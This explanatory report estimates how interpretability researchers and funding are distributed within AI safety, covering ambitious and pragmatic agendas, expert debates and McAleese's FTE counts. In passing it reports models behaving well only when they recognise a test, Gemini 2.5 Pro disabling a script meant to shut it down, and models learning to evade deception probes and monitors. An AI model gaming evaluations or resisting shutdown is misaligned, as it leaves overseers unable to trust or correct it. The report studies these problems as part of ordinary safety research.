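# How Interpretability Researchers and Funding Are Distributed: Estimates and Their Reliability

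## What is being counted and why it is hard to count

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Developers of modern AI systems design a training process that sets the millions or billions of numerical weights in a neural network, so the finished network may translate, write code or refuse a request without anyone, including its developers, knowing how. Researchers hope that examining the inside will expose problems that outside testing can miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

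Much interpretability research belongs to technical AI safety, the scientific and engineering work on preventing harm from advanced AI, as distinct from policy and advocacy. People who fund the field or plan a career in it want to know how large interpretability is within AI safety, and how it divides between work aimed at fully understanding a model and work aimed at near-term safety uses. No official register records either figure, so the available numbers are estimates that depend heavily on definitions.

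### Interpretability and its neighbours

Explainable AI (XAI) is the older and broader literature on explaining model decisions to users. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, XAI methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input (e.g. income or past defaults) contributed to that decision. Saliency maps do something similar for the pixels of an image. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these methods identify which inputs matter but don't explain the computation between input and output. Tallies of AI safety work usually include only part of this literature.

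Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the features and computations inside a neural network and show how they cause its outputs. A feature is, roughly, a property that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a small group of connected parts of the network that together carry out one task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older attribution methods, which address why a model made one decision, with mechanistic work, which addresses how it solves a whole class of problems. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in 2020, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps.

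### An ambitious project and a pragmatic one

Ambitious interpretability aims for a near-complete, reliable account of how a model works, even if uses come later. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao writes that the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work". Pragmatic interpretability uses any method of examining a model's internals that helps with a concrete safety problem, and judges the method by measured results on that problem. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where it also announced its move away from complete reverse-engineering.

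Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pursued the ambitious goal on a very small scale in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. Then they worked out how one model decides whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. Early in the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the point where the model must choose.

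That circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the diagram shows all of it. The researchers also tested such circuits by freezing everything outside a circuit at its average value, and the model still did the task. Its performance fell badly when they disabled only the circuit. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day each. The models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best commercial systems.

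A pragmatic project can look quite different. It might train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as deception from a model's internal activity. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained theirs using short factual statements and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model each statement twice, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a deceptive person. Because the statement was the same both times, the difference in internal activity came from the instruction, and the probe learned to tell the two apart. The researchers dropped the last five tokens (word fragments) of every statement to stop the probe from picking up whether the statement was true instead.

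The test is then whether the probe flags deception in answers that the model writes itself. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the best-matched probe for each dataset, with hindsight, raised the average to 0.797. This procedure does not explain how the model produces a lie, but a probe used only to flag lies does not need to. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since trained larger probes on far more varied examples. On two tests of sabotage by AI agents, the best of these probes beat monitors that read only the agents' actions.

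These two projects are easy to classify, but many others are not, because the same technique can serve either goal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is a small network that learns to break a model's internal activity into many separate features that are easier to interpret. The DeepMind team took up SAEs for an ambitious goal, a readable representation of any internal activity, but now sees them as mainly useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a method from an orientation, meaning a research programme with its own goals and assumptions. They describe six orientations, including the pragmatic, the ambitious, and one that studies how models develop during training. Anyone counting with only the first two categories has to put work from the other four in one of them or leave it out.

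Even the quotation-mark project is hard to classify. Barez and colleagues say that building models to be interpretable blurs the line between pragmatic work and the pursuit of full understanding, since it makes a practical change to the design for the sake of full understanding. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that if "full understanding" means only giving more robust answers than the pragmatic methods do, it is unclear why the work deserves a separate name.

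### Why a large share is not the same as too much

Discussions of the balance use several terms from economics and research management. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared goal and method, such as detecting deception with probes. The portfolio is how a field divides its people and money among its agendas. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year, so two half-time researchers count as one FTE. Marginal value is what one more researcher or dollar would add to an agenda, as distinct from the average value of those already there.

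Headcounts don't show the marginal value of more funding, which is what anyone deciding where the next dollar should go needs to know. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 60 work on agenda A and produce 120 useful results a year, or two each, while 10 work on agenda B and produce 40, or four each. The shares and averages make A look overcrowded, but they don't show how much one more researcher would add to either agenda.

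But suppose B's ten people already run nearly every experiment that today's models allow. An eleventh person would add half a result a year, while a sixty-first person in A would add a whole one. The next hire should then go to A, even though A is six times the size of B. If the sixty-first person in A would instead add only a tenth of a result, the next hire should go to B, even though the headcounts are the same.

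Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate how much a large investment in mechanistic interpretability would further improve safety, compared with other uses of the same resources. The DeepMind team also bases its case on what one additional researcher would contribute, but concedes that it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

### Five things to count

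Research effort is not directly observable, so estimates rely on stand-ins. There are five in common use.

- People. A headcount or an FTE estimate stands in for labour. It usually treats a first-year student and a team leader alike, and it leaves out computing power, which can be a large part of the cost of a project.
- Papers stand in for finished output. Abandoned projects and work that companies keep private do not appear. Arb Research, the group behind a regular review of the field, admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper.
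- Grants stand in for the priorities of foundations and governments. A company that pays its own interpretability team needs no grant, so its work is invisible here.
- Company spending, together with the money that start-ups raise from investors, stands in for commercial commitment. Outsiders often have to infer it from team sizes or funding announcements, and some of the money pays for products that have little to do with safety.
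- Stated opinions, in surveys and joint reviews, stand in for expert judgement about what the field needs. They can address marginal value directly, which the other measures cannot. They are also cheap to give, and researchers tend to have a stake in their own agenda.

The measures can move in different directions. If a company hires ten academics who were funded by grants and published all their work, grant funding and the number of papers fall, company spending rises, and the number of people in the field stays the same.

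### Where the field ends

Whichever measure analysts use, they must first decide where the boundary of the field lies and what kind of thing goes into each category. For example, they must decide whether a university researcher who trains probes to detect deception in language models is doing mechanistic interpretability.

Under the criteria of Barez and colleagues, a researcher who only trains probes does not yet count. They require that the work engage with a model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them, for instance by switching off a component and watching what changes. A plain probe shows that information is present in the internal activity, but not whether the model uses it. Her work counts once she takes the pattern her probe found, alters it inside the model and tests whether the model's behaviour changes too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in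 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also defines the field narrowly. It requires causal explanations of the process from end to end and excludes concept-based work, which includes most probes.

Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, treat the search for known concepts inside a network, including with probes, as one of the field's two main approaches, though they grant that probes detect correlations. The DeepMind team sorts work by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it tries to explain anything. A probe that serves only as an alarm uses the internals but explains nothing, so the team places it under "model internals", a category outside mechanistic interpretability, although they welcome such probes in their pragmatic programme.

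Sometimes the boundary has little to do with the work itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research on AI, and the narrow cultural use covers only work from the community that grew up around AI safety, regardless of method. Researchers in language processing were training probes by 2016, several years before the mechanistic community turned to language models. If the university researcher comes from that older tradition, the narrow cultural use excludes her but includes a colleague from the safety community who trains the same probe. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", so a keyword search is likely to undercount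 people like her.

The boundary of AI safety is also hard to draw. A probe for deception probably counts as safety work and a probe for grammar probably does not, even though the researcher may well use the same code for both.

Defining interpretability narrowly lowers the count of projects and can also change the measured balance between types of work. For example, a field might have 60 ambitious projects and 40 pragmatic ones, 30 of which train probes without causal tests. An analyst who requires causal tests would exclude those 30, raising the ambitious share from 60% to about 86%.

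### What goes into each category

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of boundary. An analyst can classify whole organisations, people, projects or papers, and published reviews differ on this. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* groups work into agendas, each with a stated aim, some names and an FTE estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies papers, using a language model to assign a category to every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences based on its title and abstract.

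Suppose the university researcher spends half her time on teaching and half on research. Most of her research time goes into the deception probe, and a fifth goes into a second project, in which she intervenes on a model's internals to find out what makes it refuse requests. In one year she publishes two papers on the probe and one on refusal. The table shows what she adds to a count of the field under a broad and a strict boundary.

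| Unit | Any work on a model's internals | Internals plus a causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation, by main activity | 0 | 0 |
| Person, by main line of work | 1 | 0 |
| Person, by working time (FTE) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Project | 2 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 1 |

A count of interpretability organisations misses a university researcher who works on probes and a refusal project, because a university is not an interpretability organisation. If she did the same work at a small interpretability company, the count might include all its staff, even the office manager. Sorting people by their main line of work either counts all of a person's work or none of it, and under the strict boundary neither her probes nor her refusal project is counted. Counting papers gives more weight to people who publish often. Papers also have co-authors, so three papers may represent a quarter of one person's year or the full-time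 work of a dozen people.

Lists of names are also hard to turn into headcounts because one person can appear under several agendas. The *Shallow Review* names the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people associated with pragmatic interpretability. Neither can be working on it anything close to full-time, so adding up the names would overstate the number of researchers on the agenda by two.

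## Competing views on whether the balance is right

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the next person to join the field should take up pragmatic or ambitious work. People across AI safety also disagree about whether interpretability has too many researchers or too few. Every position combines a claim about where people work now with a claim about how useful the work is, and a good count could test only the first.

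### The case for more pragmatic work

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case only at the margin. They think the next researcher who shares their goals should probably be pragmatic, whether at a company or a university. They call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't want it to stop. Their goal is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to go well. They want research to pay off within about ten years and especially value work that would pay off in two to five.

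Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The company's existing tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a pattern that they can add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. When they subtracted the pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They did this while understanding very little else about what was happening in the model, and SAEs, despite the enormous effort the field had put into them, did no better than the vector.

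The DeepMind team notes that the pattern might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think that happened.

The team also draws on its own regrets about SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity with a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for anything else. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. It now recommends proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones.

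The team has the impression that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven basic science over pragmatic work. They expect such science to be over-represented relative to its value because many researchers find it most appealing. The team knows the field well but offers no count of researchers, which could check this impression. Even if it is right, the advice to do more pragmatic work follows only if one more pragmatic researcher would achieve more than one more curiosity-driven researcher. The evidence for that is a set of projects that the team has seen go well or badly.

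The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Ngo's examples are people whose curiosity led to major discoveries, so they don't show how often curiosity does not. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but its members disagree about how much to prioritise it. Ngo and Shah could also disagree about this even if they agreed on how many researchers work in each area.

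Advice about what an additional researcher should work on also goes out of date if enough researchers follow it. The team says it looks forward to a time when pragmatic work is no longer neglected. A headcount from before the essay appeared in December 2025 is enough to judge whether the advice was right then, but not whether it is still right.

### The case for protecting ambitious work

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind essay, as a personal opinion and not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares full understanding of a model to a debugger, which lets a programmer see everything a program is doing at a given moment. Without one, programmers insert lines that print a few values at a time, and can work for a long time on wrong assumptions. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward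 behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it is well behaved.

Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so safety methods that work now may fail. Developers who know why a method works, and not only that it works, have a better chance of noticing in time that it is about to fail.

Both arguments concern usefulness, but the essay's account of publishing bears on the supply of researchers. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and make progress by passing gradually stricter ones. But few people want to write a paper that passes a stricter test, because the behaviour it explains may be no more impressive than the one explained in the last paper.

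In 2022, for example, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and with a slightly stricter test. Someone who looks only at what the models were doing would see little progress. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the older work, because Gao's team used its specially trained sparse models.)

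This is a plausible reason to expect too little rigorous ambitious work, but Gao doesn't estimate how many people it has put off. Gao's proposed remedy, that the field value rigour more, is also social and might help even if no one changed research areas and no funder spent more.

Gao and the DeepMind team could both be right, even though they seem to describe opposite incentives. Gao thinks researchers avoid ambitious work, while the DeepMind team thinks they flock to curiosity-driven work. The DeepMind team points out that ambitious reverse-engineering is narrower than curiosity-driven science. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 20 are pragmatic, 15 are trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and 65 are following their curiosity elsewhere. Then most of the field is neither pragmatic nor ambitious, and both groups could reasonably ask for more people to work on their preferred approach.

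*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay from May 2026, gives another reason to expect a shortage. It distinguishes two ways to judge research: whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and whether a chosen measure improved, such as the rate of detected deception. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The essay warns that a field that tries to use both will end up using only the measure. Work on a model's internals takes more resources than prompting the model, but it has to outperform prompting to continue. Over time, the projects that remain are those that did so, whether or not they taught anyone much.

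A DeepMind project shows how this could happen. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team stopped there because the simple method had worked. This answered the safety question quickly and with little effort, but it counts for very little if research is judged by how much it adds to understanding, since nobody learned anything about the computations behind the behaviour.

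*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses the example of a method from Anthropic that trains a model to translate internal activity into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator might describe things that aren't there, and that nobody can trace an explanation back to a particular part of the activity. The essay concludes that the method may fail both as a way to understand models and as a way to monitor their safety. But it gives no rate for the invented descriptions, which could be rare or constant.

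The DeepMind team had already answered part of this criticism by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But such tasks favor studying a model's internals only if that works better than other methods often enough, and talking to the model might find the goal faster. The prediction that pragmatic standards crowd out explanation is testable, because the share of projects that explain mechanisms should fall as those standards spread. The essay doesn't measure whether that share has fallen.

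Replies to Gao's essay were mostly about whether its goal is achievable. One commenter called full human understanding unattainable because a person can't keep all the details of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that even a perfect answer to one narrow question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network undermines it. The commenter still wanted the research portfolio to include most of the ambitious agendas, partly because they seem more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

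Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods are limited because once developers select models that look good to a probe, they also reward models that hide what the probe detects. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause. This commenter liked pragmatic work too, but thought that an agenda deserves support if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. People who expect dangerous AI within three years would set a different standard, and much of the disagreement about the portfolio probably comes from differing views on when dangerous AI will arrive.

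### The case that interpretability takes too much talent

A prominent complaint in 2023, before the argument over pragmatic work, was that interpretability as a whole attracted too many people. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) examined the ways the research might reduce risk and rejected most of them. Segerie argued that other methods would usually do the same job better, especially for detecting deception, and that listing all of a model's features would not establish that it was safe, because a feature is not good or bad in itself. If a model has a feature that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun.

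Unlike most contributions to this debate, the essay includes some numbers:

- At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, all but two of the 16 research projects were on interpretability.
- Interpretability hackathons run by the organisation Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons.
- Interpretability was among the most competitive subjects to apply for at MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers.

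These figures show that interpretability was very popular with newcomers, but they are weak evidence about the workforce. ARENA sets its final projects mainly to give people engineering practice, and a hackathon lasts only a few days. Heavy competition for places can even mean that a subject has too few mentors, so many people who want to work on it never do. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented.

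Ngo disagreed strongly with this essay too. He rejected its argument about usefulness, arguing that the early students of electricity couldn't have listed its applications, and he thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how modern AI works. But he accepted that, based on the figures for junior researchers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

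Others defended the usefulness of the research. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that such a sweeping critique would have to show that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists discoveries that led to better AI systems. One discovery, the induction head (a component that continues a pattern from earlier in the text), influenced the design of some newer kinds of language model. These cases show that findings about models' internals can be useful, but several of them improved performance without obviously improving safety. Segerie had worried in 2023 that interpretability would speed up AI progress in this way.

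Segerie reviewed the essay claim by claim around January 2025. He withdrew the warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish, giving it less than a 10% chance of being right. He also admitted to overconfidence about SAEs, which had worked better than expected, and said it was a little too strong to call using interpretability to audit models for deception "out of reach". But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Anthropic's later success with steering Sonnet 4.5 partly answers this objection, since the DeepMind team can't think of an alternative that it would expect to work better in that case. But steering, like a probe used only as an alarm, explains nothing about the model, so this success supports pragmatic work more than mechanistic work.

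On the distribution of people, the review still calls for a more diverse field and welcomes the broader teaching at ARENA, MATS and the ML4Good training camps. Because of that change, the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what newcomers do now. Segerie had by then co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the essay's recommended alternative of slowing AI development by building a safety culture. Segerie therefore has a stake in the comparison, as the interpretability researchers do.

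Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has since made a milder version of the complaint. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025, he said that mechanistic interpretability is probably "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with the rest of safety. Its puzzles attract people, and it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, which develops ways to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if those systems have harmful goals.

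Nanda also thought that people in AI safety put too much weight on how neglected an area is, because researchers can't move between areas as easily as this reasoning assumes. He expected that he would be much less effective in another area, but he advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected one. If he is right, fewer interpretability researchers could usefully leave the field than its size suggests, and the best way to change the balance is through people who haven't specialised yet.

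### The case that interpretability gets too little

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that could reliably find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would get there within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

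The essay gives some evidence of progress. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei also describes how much work remained. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by that guess they had found at most 3%.

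Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and says the field needs many more academics and independent researchers. The essay contains no estimate of how many people work in the field. He compares interpretability with the speed of AI development, rather than with the rest of AI safety as Segerie did.

More people would help only if they shortened the timetable. Amodei thinks that recent work on circuits has opened up many directions to pursue in parallel. In the best case, doubling the workforce would halve the time needed, so five to ten years would become two and a half to five. Counting from April 2025, the MRI would then arrive between late 2027 and 2030, still after the earliest dates that Amodei gives for very powerful AI. If half of an eight-year programme has to happen in sequence, doubling the staff saves only two years. Amodei also supports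 export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years could give interpretability time to mature. Amodei adds that partial progress is useful too, since each advance makes it easier to find problems in models. Extra researchers would therefore be worthwhile even if they finished late, but the same is true of other safety research.

Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes a similar appeal in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time and wants "radically more investment". He expects this to work because other areas of AI, such as computer vision, advanced quickly once they grew. But people remember those areas because they succeeded, so they may not be typical of small fields that get a lot of money.

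Both companies have a commercial interest. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. This is a reason for caution about the optimistic forecasts, although urging competitors to invest more would tend to reduce that advantage. Some people in the field also disagree with the forecasts on technical grounds. Nanda's team, for instance, thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, though a reliable scan for problems might need much less.

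Nanda thinks interpretability has too large a share of AI safety but still needs more people, because he would like a much larger part of the whole AI field to work on safety. For example, if 300 of 1,000 safety researchers work on interpretability and 200 of the next 1,000 to join do too, interpretability grows to 500 people while its share falls from 30% to 25%. That would partly address both Segerie's complaint about interpretability's share and Amodei's about the absolute effort. The two complaints conflict directly only when the total number of safety researchers is fixed, as when a company has ten safety positions to fill.

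### The cruxes

Even perfect data on researchers and funding wouldn't settle some of these disagreements, such as whether full understanding is achievable, how soon dangerous AI will arrive, or whether a future model will learn to fool probes. But better numbers could change what people should do about four matters.

- How large is the field? Ho's guess is under 150 full-time researchers, while Nanda spoke of "a couple of hundred people" in mechanistic interpretability. The guesses may not cover the same people, but either would do for Amodei's argument, which needs only that the field is small next to AI development. Segerie's complaint needs a second number as well, the size of the rest of technical AI safety.
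- Who pays? A foundation can't reassign Anthropic's staff. If companies already pay for the pragmatic work that helps their products, a foundation might add more by supporting ambitious work, or by supporting safety research that no company wants. Gao's job at OpenAI shows that companies pay for some ambitious work too, so the total that companies spend isn't enough to settle this. A funder needs to know what kinds of work the money buys.
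- How does the work divide? A useful answer would separate pragmatic work from attempts at full understanding and from other curiosity-driven science. It would also give dates, because the DeepMind team's call for pragmatism may have changed the balance that it described.
- Are the estimates good enough to act on? That depends on the decision. Suppose a funder will support ambitious work if less than a quarter of the field is doing it. An estimate of 10% that could be wrong by a factor of two means a true figure between 5% and 20%, and the funder can go ahead. An estimate of 20% with the same error means anything from 10% to 40%, which doesn't settle the matter. And the funder's choice of a quarter as the threshold is already a judgement about how useful the work is.

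## Counts of researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counts AI safety researchers organisation by organisation and arrives at about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The table behind the 2025 count gives every organisation a research category, so readers can also use it to work out interpretability's share.

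### How McAleese made the estimate

McAleese began with a spreadsheet of about 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety, including Google DeepMind, university groups and a few people who work alone. Each row has a name, founding year, closing year if there is one, one research category and one figure for full-time equivalents (FTEs). The rows add up to 629 FTEs. Three organisations, with 25 FTEs between them, closed in 2024, which leaves 604.

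The FTE figures are guesses. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the research its people had published, then chose a number by intuition. For the large AI companies, McAleese relied partly on their published research agendas and tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

The guesses are rough. For example, the table originally listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A commenter noticed, McAleese promised to remove the duplicate, and the table now has one row for Apart with 30 FTEs.

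To estimate the growth rate, McAleese added up the FTEs of all the organisations that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve growing 21% a year fitted the totals best. At that rate, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years.

The spreadsheet has no staff numbers for earlier years, so McAleese used each organisation's 2025 figure for every year since it was founded. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, its first year, and shows growth only when a new organisation opens. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work, while the model has roughly 50. McAleese agreed that the model was too high and said that starting each organisation at one FTE and growing it steadily might be more realistic. The error inflates the early years most, so actual growth was probably faster than 21%.

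Another commenter put growth in AI capabilities research at 30% to 40% a year, which would mean that safety research is falling further behind. The 21% figure for safety research is probably too low, so the comparison can't establish this, though it may be true.

The estimates rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, but the field may not have doubled, because McAleese's list of organisations also got longer. The organisations in the 2025 table that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, so on the newer list the field grew by 56%. That figure is also unreliable, since it gives Anthropic the same 40 people in 2022 as in 2025. The two estimates are good evidence that the field grew a lot, but they don't give a reliable growth rate.

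### Interpretability's share

McAleese puts ten organisations in the interpretability category.

| Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

Interpretability accounts for 20% of the 604 technical FTEs, or 11% of all AI safety FTEs if the 500 non-technical ones are included. Only the miscellaneous category is larger, with 190. Evaluations (tests of what AI models can and will do) come third with 100. (McAleese's text instead lists the safety of large language models in the top three, but the rows for that category add up to only 82.) AI control has 11, which seems to support Nanda's view that interpretability is oversubscribed compared with newer areas.

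The weak point of McAleese's estimate is that it assigns each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. If Anthropic were categorised differently, interpretability would fall to 82 FTEs, or about 14%. McAleese puts DeepMind's 30 FTEs under "miscellaneous" and OpenAI's 15 in the language model category, so the interpretability total excludes Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind and Gao's colleagues on OpenAI's interpretability team.

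| Change to the labels | Interpretability FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 20% |
| Anthropic moved out | 82 | 14% |
| DeepMind moved in | 152 | 25% |
| DeepMind and OpenAI moved in | 167 | 28% |

The share can therefore double or halve depending only on how the three companies are labeled. These are extreme cases, since none of the companies has all its safety staff on one kind of work. If half of the safety staff at each company work on interpretability, the total is about 125 FTEs, or 21%, which is almost the same as the original share. The labels would then be wrong for all three companies, but the share would still be about right, because counting all of Anthropic's staff would make up for leaving out the other two companies' staff. We can't tell from the table whether the errors actually cancel like this.

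The figure for AI control is even less reliable. Ten of its 11 FTEs are at one organisation, Redwood Research. The table counts anyone who works on control at Anthropic, DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute under other categories, and it lists all 50 of the institute's FTEs under evaluations. Interpretability may well have several times as many people as control, but the table is weak evidence for a ratio of 11 to 1.

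More than half of the 122 FTEs come from two guesses, for Anthropic and Goodfire. Some people on Goodfire's team page may work in sales or operations. If a third of its 29 FTEs do, the total should be about ten lower.

The two university groups contribute only 17 FTEs. McAleese's list covers organisations visibly connected to AI safety, so a language-processing professor whose students train probes is unlikely to appear on it. The count of 122 approximates the size of the field in what Saphra and Wiegreffe call its narrow cultural sense. Counting everyone who studies the internals of models would require a different list.

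The table is also a poor guide to how interpretability's share has changed. It lists no interpretability organisation before 2021, though the research is older. Interpretability rises from 65 FTEs in 2023 to 122 in 2024, and its share of the technical total appears to jump from 12% to 20% by 2025. The whole increase comes from six organisations that opened in 2024. The largest is Goodfire, which the model counts as 29 FTEs from its first year. The category doesn't grow in 2025 because no new interpretability organisation opened, and the model would not capture any hiring at the existing ten.

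The 122 also cannot be divided into ambitious and pragmatic work. Arb Research's FTE ranges are more useful for that because they are given by agenda rather than by organisation.

### How many people the count misses

The commenters mostly thought McAleese's numbers were too low, especially for the large companies. One said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. Another was surprised that the figures for both Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that both companies had grown quickly and that an underestimate was possible. McAleese also pointed out that counting only full-time teams misses people who work on safety part-time. For example, 40 engineers at a company who each spend a quarter of their time on safety do the work of ten full-time researchers.

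A different commenter tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working in the field for years, and that there must be a similar group today whom nobody has noticed yet. If past revisions are a guide, the commenter argued, the true number is probably 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

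McAleese offered two explanations for the revisions. The new list includes more organisations, as the commenter suspected, and the method also changed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew in equal steps to its current size, while the 2025 model uses the current size for every year.

Applying the old rule to the new table shows how much the second explanation matters. DeepMind, for example, would grow from one FTE in 2010 to 30 in 2025, which gives it about 13 in 2016 instead of 30. The five organisations that opened in 2016 would have one FTE each that year, instead of 52 in total. The total for 2016 would be about 34, which is again below 50. The change of method is therefore enough to explain the revision that the commenter cited, which removes most of the support for the range of 50% to 100%.

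The count is probably still too low. The comment about DeepMind suggests that the count for that lab was at least a quarter too low, and the list also omits some university researchers, which is unrelated to the growth model. But nobody in the discussion had a good way to measure the gap, and a statistical correction for missing people would need more than one list.

The balance between research areas depends more on what the missing people work on than on how many there are. Suppose the true technical total is 1,208, twice McAleese's figure. If a fifth of the missing people work on interpretability, the field has 244 interpretability FTEs and the share is still 20%. The share is 10% if none of them do and 35% if half do. Researchers in universities and large companies are the most likely to be missing, and both employ many interpretability researchers, so there is no strong reason to think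 the 20% estimate is too high.

### Comparison with looser estimates

The introduction to Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded a few months before McAleese's count appeared, describes mechanistic interpretability as growing from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". Nanda himself said a couple of hundred people, and neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was reached.

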